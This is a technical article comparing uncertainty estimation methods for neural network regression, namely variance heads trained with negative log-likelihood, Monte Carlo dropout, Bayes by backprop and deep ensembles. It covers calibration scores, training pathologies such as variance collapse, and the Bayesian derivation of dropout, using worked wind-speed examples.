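# Direct and implicit uncertainty estimation in neural networks: variance prediction, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by backprop and ensembles compared

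## Predictive distributions, and the direct and implicit ways to produce them

Uncertainty estimation in neural networks attaches to each prediction a measure of how wrong it may be. For networks that predict a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, there are two common ways to do this. In direct variance prediction, the network has an extra output trained to predict the variance of the outcome. Implicit methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by backprop, run a network many times with random changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and measure the spread of the answers. Deep ensembles, which pool several separately trained networks, usually use both predicted variances and the spread of the networks' answers. Anyone choosing between these methods wants to know whether the stated probabilities match what happens and whether retraining would give much the same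 answer, because a method can do well on one count and badly on the other.

### From one number to a distribution

Suppose a network uses the latest measurements to predict the average wind speed at a wind farm two hours from now. An ordinary regression network outputs a single number, such as 10 metres per second, and is trained to minimise the mean squared error. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that this loss does not capture predictive uncertainty. The network may output 10 both in settled weather and when a storm front is approaching. Classification networks, by contrast, output a probability for every class by default. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) starts from this contrast.

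A predictive distribution gives a probability for every range of outcomes. Regression usually uses a normal distribution, which needs only a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x. If the predicted wind speed has a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), the central 90% interval runs from about 6.7 to 13.3, and the chance of a wind below 7 is 6.7%. With a standard deviation of 1, that chance drops to 0.13%. The point prediction is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help an operator decide whether to keep a backup generator running.

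### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two reasons a predictive distribution can be wide. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model generated the data, and enough data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty can be constant across inputs (homoscedastic) or vary with the input (heteroscedastic). In their example of the latter, a model that estimates distance from a photograph should give a confident answer for a richly textured scene and a very uncertain one for a featureless wall.

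Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over the network's weights w. The prior p(w) is the distribution before any data, for instance a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the data D to give the posterior p(w | D), the distribution over the weights once the data count. A prediction then averages over every setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

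$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, researchers can compute this posterior exactly only for the simplest networks. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by backprop are two ways of approximating it.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give a case in which two reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. After training, only two models of a yes-or-no event remain plausible: one puts the probability of "yes" at 0 and the other puts it at 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models left. Aleatoric uncertainty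 has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves an error that a more flexible model would remove but more data would not, and researchers disagree about whether to call that error aleatoric or epistemic.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct ideas, including data dispersion, predictive performance and the expected gain from new data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers a workable answer, which is that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, more input features or a richer class of models. At the wind farm, adding a barometer might let the network predict part of what had been treated as noise. When researchers compare methods with the inputs and architecture held fixed, the resource is training data, and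 the two words have a reasonably clear meaning. Even then, a method's estimates may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

### Direct and implicit methods

*A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups methods by whether their uncertainty comes from a trained variance head, the network output that gives the predicted variance. The direct methods are a single variance network, labelled MAP, and a deep ensemble of five such networks. The implicit methods are Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by backprop. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages many random passes, 50 in this study. Bayes by backprop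 learns a distribution for every weight, with a mean and a spread, then draws sets of weights from these distributions, also 50 in this study.

Putting deep ensembles in the direct group is debatable. Each member has a variance head, but disagreement among the members also widens the pooled distribution, just as the spread of dropout passes does. *LUVLi Face Alignment* (2020) divides methods into sampling-based and sampling-free, and places ensembles with dropout in the sampling-based group. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reserves the term "Direct Modeling" for networks that output a distribution in a single pass, and contrasts these with dropout and deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg put ensembles in a separate class, "explicit members", because each member is a fixed network after training and nothing random happens at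 prediction time.

Zhan and colleagues' grouping suits their purpose because they study instability that they link to the loss for training a variance head, and every ensemble member trains with that loss. The sampling-based grouping is more natural for asking what the spread of predictions means.

The same paper defines implicit methods as having no dedicated variance head, but its implementation appendix describes a common network for all the methods, with two outputs, the mean and the logarithm of the variance. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the dropout networks also had trained variance outputs, the comparison would not cleanly separate methods with a variance head from methods without one.

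### The law of total variance

A piece of elementary probability shows how the two sources add up. Take M networks, which may be ensemble members, dropout passes or draws of the weights, and let network m predict a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Giving each network equal weight, the variance of the pooled distribution is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

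where μ̄ is the average of the means. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, derive this for any method that produces several predictions, and treat ensembling as one more way of sampling. The mean of the variances stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three sampled networks predict wind speeds of 9, 10 and 11, each with a variance of 4. The mean of the variances is 4. The predicted means lie 1, 0 and 1 away from their average of 10, so their variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The total variance is 4.67, which gives a standard deviation of 2.16, compared with 2 for each network alone. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, the number of networks, which turns 0.67 into 1. This choice matters with three networks but hardly matters with fifty. The pooled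 distribution is a mixture of three normal distributions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace such a mixture with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easier to compute.

The methods differ in which part of the sum they supply.

| Method | Mean of the variances | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|
| Single variance network | Predicted for each input | None, as there is only one network |
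| Monte Carlo dropout, original form | One constant for all inputs | Spread over random passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout with a variance head | Average prediction over passes | Spread over random passes |
| Bayes by backprop | A constant, or the average from a variance head | Spread over sampled weights |
| Deep ensemble with variance heads | Average prediction over members | Disagreement between members |

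In the original form of Monte Carlo dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), the predictive variance is the sample variance of the outputs across random passes plus a constant, the inverse of the model's precision. Kendall and Gal added the variance head, so that each pass yields a mean and a variance. They also state that a single variance network does not capture epistemic uncertainty at all. Its only uncertainty estimate comes from the variance head, and the training data do not determine what that head should output on unfamiliar inputs.

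The formula gives the exact variance of the mixture, but the mixture may be wrong. If all three networks make the same mistake, their means agree, so the variance of the means is small and the total variance understates the error.

### Calibration, sharpness and the scores

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, supply most of the terms for judging a predictive distribution. Calibration is statistical consistency between the forecasts and the outcomes, so events given a probability of 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Their rule is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval, is the simplest check of calibration. A 90% interval should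 contain about 90% of outcomes. If intervals consistently contain too many or too few outcomes, recalibration on held-out data can often correct them after training.

One of their simulations shows that good coverage does not make a forecast useful. In each of 10,000 rounds, a state μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues exactly the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues the same distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. But the climatological intervals were wider (4.65 against 3.29) and identical in every round. At the wind farm, this forecaster would issue the same numbers before a calm and before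 a gale, so its forecasts could not inform any decision about the coming hour.

A fuller check than coverage is a histogram of where each outcome falls within its predictive distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat histogram suggests calibration, a hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a U shape often means they are too narrow. But a flat histogram can mislead, as Gneiting and colleagues show with a forecaster who picks at random among three faulty forecasts, one centred too high, one centred too low and one too wide. The faults cancel, so the histogram looks flat and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes.

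Scores that combine calibration and sharpness in one number avoid part of this problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome y. For a normal distribution it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

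The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution F with the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The form on the right suits implicit methods because it needs only samples. CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast. Lower is better for both scores.

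NLL penalizes overconfident errors more heavily than CRPS does. Compare two wind forecasts with a mean of 10, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other of 1. If the wind is 10, the narrow forecast scores better on both NLL (0.92 against 1.61) and CRPS (0.23 against 0.47). If the wind is 13, the narrow forecast scores worse on both, but the gap is much larger on NLL (5.42 against 2.74) than on CRPS (2.44 against 1.99). A few badly overconfident predictions can therefore dominate an average NLL, and Gneiting and colleagues describe CRPS as the more robust of the two. In their simulation, CRPS also distinguishes the ideal forecaster (0.56) from the climatological one (0.78), which coverage could not do.

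For classification, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the result, coded 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, averaged over the classes. It is proper, and CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t", integrated over all thresholds t. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions. If a network is 90% confident in 100 cases and right in 80, that bin has a gap of 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that ECE is sensitive to bin size. It also has the same weakness as coverage, since a classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input can reach a perfect zero.

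### What "stable" can mean

A claim that an uncertainty estimate is stable may concern retraining, repeated random passes through one trained network, or data unlike the training data.

Zhan and colleagues retrain each method 50 times and measure the variance of its average CRPS on a test set, which depends on the training examples and the random start. This variance differed between methods and changed with the amount of training data. On several real datasets, the direct methods showed sharp peaks of variance at intermediate training sizes. Low variance does not prove that a method is good, since even the climatological forecaster would come out almost identical from every training sample. The average can also stay steady while the individual distributions change, because changes at some inputs can offset changes at others.

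Random passes introduce an error of a different kind, which only sampling methods have. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give its exact size. Let μ₂ be the true variance of a trained dropout network's output over its random passes, and μ₄ the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean. With T passes, the estimated mean has a sampling variance of μ₂/T, and the estimated variance has a sampling variance of

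$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\mu_2^2\right)$$

If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the second expression simplifies to 2μ₂²/(T − 1). The estimated variance at a single input is then typically off by about 20% with 50 passes and 10% with 200.

Averages over many inputs settle after fewer passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of binary classifiers, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), on brain tumours, tried 10 to 100 passes and considered the number sufficient once adding more barely changed the average uncertainty. That criterion suits a comparison of methods better than a decision about one patient, whose estimate may still be noisy. Extra passes only bring the estimate closer to the dropout network's own distribution, which Pim and Pryer note may be miscalibrated.

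Under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, a stable method should become more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, so that its stated probabilities remain accurate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four methods on a one-dimensional regression problem: a Gaussian process (a statistical model that defines a distribution over functions), a network with intervals set from held-out errors, a Bayesian neural network, and an ensemble whose training pushes the members apart. Inside the training region, all four reproduced the target with similar accuracy and similar uncertainty bands. Outside it, the bands visibly diverged because each method relies on its own built-in assumptions there. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise conclude from larger benchmarks that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

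## Predicting the variance directly: the loss and its gradients

Datasets do not record the correct variance for each input, so a variance head has no ready-made target. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend (1994) assumed that outcomes follow a normal distribution around the predicted mean and chose the network's weights to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. This makes the NLL a training loss instead of a score, and the squared error of the mean becomes the target for the variance.

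### Two outputs and one loss

The network has one output for the mean μ and another for the variance σ². A variance must be positive, but a raw network output z can be any number. Stirn and Knowles's *Variational Variance* (2020) passes z through the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The other common choice is to read the raw output as the logarithm of the variance, s = log σ². Nix and Weigend's exponential output unit amounts to the same thing. In this form, which *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses for measurements of fusion plasmas, the loss for one data point is

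$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2 + s\right]$$

This is the NLL without its constant term. A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but adds to the second term.

Gradient descent moves each output against the derivative of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

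The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is the error, μ − y, divided by the predicted variance. The derivative with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error, so training raises a variance below that value and lowers one above it. Suppose the network predicts a wind speed of 10 with a variance of 4, and the wind turns out to be 13. The derivatives are −3/4 = −0.75 and (4 − 9)/32 = −0.16, so a training step raises both the mean and the variance. If the network outputs the log-variance instead, the derivative with respect to that output is ½(1 − (y − μ)²/σ²).

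Averaged over many outcomes at the same input, the loss is lowest when μ is the true mean. For any other μ, the best variance is the true noise variance plus the squared distance between μ and the true mean. The variance head therefore learns the noise together with any remaining error in the mean, so its output can be called "aleatoric" only if the predicted mean is accurate. Nix and Weigend used this effect on laser recordings, where the known noise was only a small, uniform rounding error. The predicted variance showed where their model fitted the laser's behaviour badly.

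### Badly fitted points lose influence

The loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so equal errors can have very unequal effects on the predicted mean. Suppose the prediction is off by 1 at two points, with predicted variances of 0.1 and 10. The gradients with respect to the mean have magnitudes of 10 and 0.1, a ratio of 100. If the loss were half the squared error, both would have magnitude 1.

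If the variances are right, this keeps outliers in noisy regions from drawing the network away from regions it could fit well, which Nix and Weigend call "weighted regression". *Halo* (2026) reports that learning the scale of the errors also improves point forecasts for time series. But early in training, a large error may only mean that the network has not yet learned that part of the data.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a feedback loop. Where the mean fits badly, the predicted variance rises to match the errors, which weakens those points' pull on the mean and slows its improvement there. The variance shrinks where the mean fits well, so the pull of those points grows. Once the variance at each point equals the squared error, the pull is 1 divided by the size of the error.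 A point with an error of 3 then pulls one-thirtieth as hard as a point with an error of 0.1, whereas under squared error it would pull 30 times as hard.

Their demonstration uses a sine wave with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01, against an amplitude of 0.4). A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the NLL, the network first settled on roughly a straight line, then began to fit the wave from one end, and still had not fitted part of it after ten million updates. The weighting had the same effect as drawing a point from that part with probability 1 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 1,000 as under uniform sampling.

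Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, argue that the problem is worse when some outcomes are rare, such as very old ages when estimating age from faces. Rare cases tend to have the largest errors, so they need the most correction but get the weakest training signal.

Nix and Weigend had already met this problem, and they avoided it by training in three phases:

1. Split the data into halves A and B. Train the mean on A with squared error, and stop when the error on B is lowest.
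2. Freeze the mean, and train the variance output to predict the squared errors on B.
3. Split the data afresh and train the whole network on the NLL.

Researchers disagree about how often the loop does harm in practice. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally saw no harm when they trained networks until the mean had converged. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had finished improving. Stopping early may explain some reported failures, but not the one on the sine wave, where ten million updates were not enough.

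### Variance collapse

A large network can fit its training points exactly, including their noise. When the error at a point is zero, the loss there is ½ log σ², which has no lower limit. It is 0 at a variance of 1, −2.3 at 0.01 and −6.9 at one millionth. Its derivative with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), which grows as the variance shrinks, so the loss falls faster as the variance approaches zero.

Predicting too small a variance can lead to a high loss on new data. If a new outcome near that point differs from the prediction by 1, the loss is 0.5 with a variance of 1 and 47.7 with a variance of 0.01.

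Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a single exact fit is enough to cause this. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a penalty keeps the mean function too flat and the variance head fits all the structure in the data as noise.

Their later paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), replaces the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions, so that the result does not depend on the architecture. It proves that the NLL without penalties has no finite minimum. Penalizing only the mean or only the variance does not solve the problem, because the loss still has no lower bound. Both need a penalty, for instance on the squared size of the weights θ for the mean and φ for the variance:

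$$\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_\mu \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_\sigma \lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

In their experiments, only a fairly narrow range of penalty strengths avoided both failures. The change from one failure to the other was abrupt, and results varied substantially between repeated runs. The theory reduces the search for good settings from two dimensions to one but does not eliminate it.

Jordahn and colleagues object that such tuning is often impractical for large models. They also doubt that penalizing the mean is the right approach, since very large networks can keep improving on new data after they fit the training data exactly.

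### Features that serve only the mean

Most networks compute the mean and variance from the same learned features. Jordahn and colleagues give a simple case in which features learned for the mean are not enough to predict the variance. In their example, y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is standard normal noise, so the mean depends only on x₁ and the spread only on x₂. A network trained to predict the mean does not need x₂, and if its last layer discards x₂, no variance head attached to that layer can recover it. At the wind farm, wind direction might be essential for predicting how gusty the wind will be, even if it is useless for predicting the average speed.

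Even if the features keep the information, the variance head may not be able to use it. A linear head followed by softplus can only rise or fall along one direction in feature space, so it cannot represent a variance that grows on every side of a central region.

Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, connected both to the mean's hidden layer and directly to the inputs. In their experience, a variance output that used only the mean's hidden units did worse. In joint training, the variance loss affects the shared features, which can interfere with the mean prediction.

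### Beta-NLL and the faithful method

Seitzer and colleagues' beta-NLL multiplies the loss at each point by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the enclosed number as a constant when computing derivatives. The derivatives become

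$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At β = 0.5, the value that Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the gradient for the mean is the error divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance. Errors at the two points with variances of 0.1 and 10 then have weights of 3.16 and 0.316, so the ratio between the weights falls from 100 to 10.

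The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss above would simplify at β = 1 to ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)², and the variance would settle at about 0.37 for every input, whatever the errors. With the stop-gradient, the best variance is still the squared error. The weighting makes the value of beta-NLL meaningless as a score, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

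Even at β = 1, the variance loss still affects the shared layers. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove this influence as well. They call a network faithful if adding a variance head does not make its mean less accurate. Their method trains the mean on squared error and prevents the variance loss from changing either the mean or the shared features z:

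$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{NLL}\big(y;\ \lfloor\mu\rfloor,\ \sigma^2(\lfloor z\rfloor)\big)$$

They prove that, with the same random seed, every update to the mean is identical to the update in a network without a variance head. However, the shared features are trained only for the mean, so they may lack information needed to predict the variance. The method also does not prevent variance collapse, because a mean trained on squared error can still fit the training points exactly.

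Zhou and colleagues go further and make a point's weight in the mean loss increase with its predicted standard deviation. This helps if the point is hard to learn, but it also gives more influence to points that are merely noisy.

### Natural parameters, Student-t likelihoods and priors

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, keep the normal likelihood but change what the network outputs. Instead of μ and σ², it predicts the "natural parameters" of the normal distribution:

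$$\eta_1=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta_2=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second must be negative, which *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) ensures by setting it to −½ times the exponential of a raw output. The NLL, without its constant, is then

$$-\eta_1 y-\eta_2 y^2-\frac{\eta_1^2}{4\eta_2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(-2\eta_2)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to η₁ is the error μ − y, without division by the variance. The predicted variance is σ² = −1/(2η₂), and the predicted mean is μ = η₁σ².

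On a small example, Fishkov and colleagues found that this version needed more training steps but had a much steadier loss. One drawback is that the mean now depends on both outputs. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that natural parameters gave less accurate predictions on noise-free data than either the ordinary NLL or squared error.

A different approach is to admit uncertainty about the variance itself. A squared error is a poor guide to the variance when data are scarce: for normal noise, 68% of squared errors are smaller than the true variance. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, therefore let the network output the two parameters, a and b, of an inverse-gamma distribution over the variance. Averaging the normal distribution over all these possible variances gives a Student-t distribution,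 which has heavier tails. The pull on the mean becomes

$$\frac{(2a+1)(y-\mu)}{2b+(y-\mu)^2}$$

When a and b are fixed, a very large error has little influence, so outliers do less damage. But the network also learns b, and if the error at a point is exactly zero, the loss still falls without limit as b approaches zero. A Student-t likelihood alone therefore does not prevent collapse.

*Variational Variance* places a fixed prior on the precision, 1/σ², and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's distribution over the precision differs from that prior. Stirn and colleagues note that a well-chosen prior discourages both the tiny variances seen in collapse and the inflated variances that hide a poor estimate of the mean, but the result depends on the choice of prior.

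### Fitting the variance on held-out data

In Nix and Weigend's second phase, the variance output learns from data that the mean was not trained on. They swapped the halves because any overfitting in the first phase would make the errors on A too small. Jordahn and colleagues build their whole method on this step:

1. Train a network to predict only the mean, then freeze it.
2. Run held-out examples through it and record the features at every layer.
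3. For each layer, fit a linear variance head with a softplus output by minimizing the NLL on the held-out examples.
4. Average the resulting normal distributions, one per layer.

The mean keeps its accuracy because it is fixed after the first step. The variance is fitted to held-out errors, so an exact fit to the training data no longer drives it to zero. The variance heads also use the earlier layers, which may contain information that the last layer has discarded. All the distributions share one mean, so averaging them adds no variance from differences between means, and the result does not measure disagreement between models.

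This method needs held-out data, but the alternatives may too. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the mean and variance jointly had extremely poor NLLs on new data unless the variances were rescaled using held-out examples.

### One pass, and no guidance away from the data

The strongest argument for direct variance prediction is that one network can learn how noise changes with the input and predict it in a single run. Nix and Weigend tested this on artificial data whose noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02, training on 1,000 points and evaluating on 100,000 new ones. Of the new outcomes, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation of the mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of an exact normal distribution. The squared error of the predicted mean, as a share of the total variance, fell from 0.593 after the first training phase to 0.570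 after the third, compared with 0.563 for the true function. On the laser data, where the errors were not normal, coverage on new points was lower, at 63.1% and 88.0%.

These results concern inputs like those in the training data. The loss is a sum over training points, so none of its terms involves the variance at inputs far from all of them. Detlefsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a noisy curve sampled between 0 and 10. The fitted mean was almost perfect inside that range, but the predicted variance was too small there and did not rise outside it, where the mean was wrong. In Fishkov and colleagues' example, the variance collapsed away from the data when the network used the ordinary outputs and stayed roughly constant when it used natural parameters, so in neither case could it be used to identify unfamiliar inputs.

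Detlefsen and colleagues add the missing behaviour by hand. Their network measures the distance δ from an input to the nearest of several learned reference points, which stand in for the training data. It then blends the predicted variance with a preset value η:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{final}}(x)=(1-\nu(\delta))\,\sigma^2(x)+\nu(\delta)\,\eta$$

The weight ν rises from about 0 near the data to 1 far away. If the head predicts a variance of 4 and η is 25, an input with ν = 0.5 gets a variance of 14.5. The variance now grows with distance, but the user has to choose its limit, η, because the data contain no information about it. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) instead trains a variance network together with a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

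## Monte Carlo dropout: the derivation and the dispute over it

A variance head estimates the noise in the outcomes, but its loss does not determine what it outputs far from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout instead measures how much one network's predictions change when random units drop out. Its inventors present it as approximate Bayesian inference, but other researchers have disputed that interpretation since 2016.

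### Random passes through one network

Dropout was introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting. The original method, as described in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019), sets each unit's output to zero with probability p at each training step. This probability, the dropout rate, was 0.2 for inputs and 0.5 for hidden units. Fewer units are active during training than at prediction time, so the outputs need rescaling, commonly by dividing the surviving ones by 1 − p during training. Ordinary dropout is turned off after training, and the full network gives a single prediction.

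Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random masks:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
2. For a new input, draw T random sets of masks and run the network once with each, which gives predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
3. Use their average, ȳ, as the predicted mean.
4. Compute their variance and add a constant for the noise in the outcome.

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \bar y)^2$$

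The constant τ is the noise precision, the inverse of the noise variance. Suppose five passes predict wind speeds of 9.4, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.6, and the noise variance is 4. The predictions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.16, so the total variance is 4.16.

Averaging the passes can also give slightly better predictions than the full network. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal reports that averaging 100 passes lowered one image classifier's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 7.95% to 7.71% without changing its weights. He saw no gain on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

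Gal points out in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that if a network takes a single number as input and has a dropout rate of 0.1 in the first layer, a tenth of the sampled networks lose that input. His remedy is to use no dropout in the first layer.

### From dropout to an approximate posterior

Variational inference replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, q(w). It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising the divergence from q to the posterior is equivalent to minimising

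$$-\int q(w)\,\log p(Y \mid X, w)\,dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where X and Y are the training inputs and outcomes. The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data. The second keeps q close to the prior.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani choose a family that matches dropout. The random weight matrix of layer i is

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p_i)$$

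Here M_i contains the weights that training adjusts, and each z is 1 with probability 1 − p_i and 0 otherwise. When a z is 0, it sets a whole column of weights to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds it. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as drawing a dropout mask.

Three steps turn the variational objective into the usual training loss. First, a single random mask per data point stands in for the integral. With normal noise of precision τ, the fit term for that point becomes τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. Second, if the prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/l², the KL term is approximately (1 − p_i)l²/2 times the squared size of M_i, plus terms that do not depend on the weights. Third, dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of data points, gives

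$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \sum_i \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\lVert M_i\rVert^2$$

with a similar penalty on the biases. This is squared error with dropout and weight decay, so the argument also covers networks that people trained with no thought of Bayesian inference.

It also ties the weight decay λ to the noise precision:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

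With 1,000 data points, a dropout rate of 0.1, l = 1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001, the precision τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is 0.22. Doubling the weight decay doubles the noise variance. But l has to be chosen, because the data do not determine it. In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani set l to 0.01 for most datasets and tuned the noise term by searching for the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data.

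The derivation shows what dropout training minimises, but not that the minimum is close to the true posterior. The family of approximating distributions is narrow, because every sampled network uses the same M with some entries set to zero. The dropout rate is not fitted. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, notes that the user chooses the rate and that it then stays fixed.

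### A spread that does not shrink with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout spread need not do so, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof. The loss is an average over the data, so if the dropout rate and penalty are fixed, copying every data point a thousand times leaves the loss, the best weights and the distribution of predictions unchanged. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that learn by trial and error, which could not use the dropout spread to distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones.

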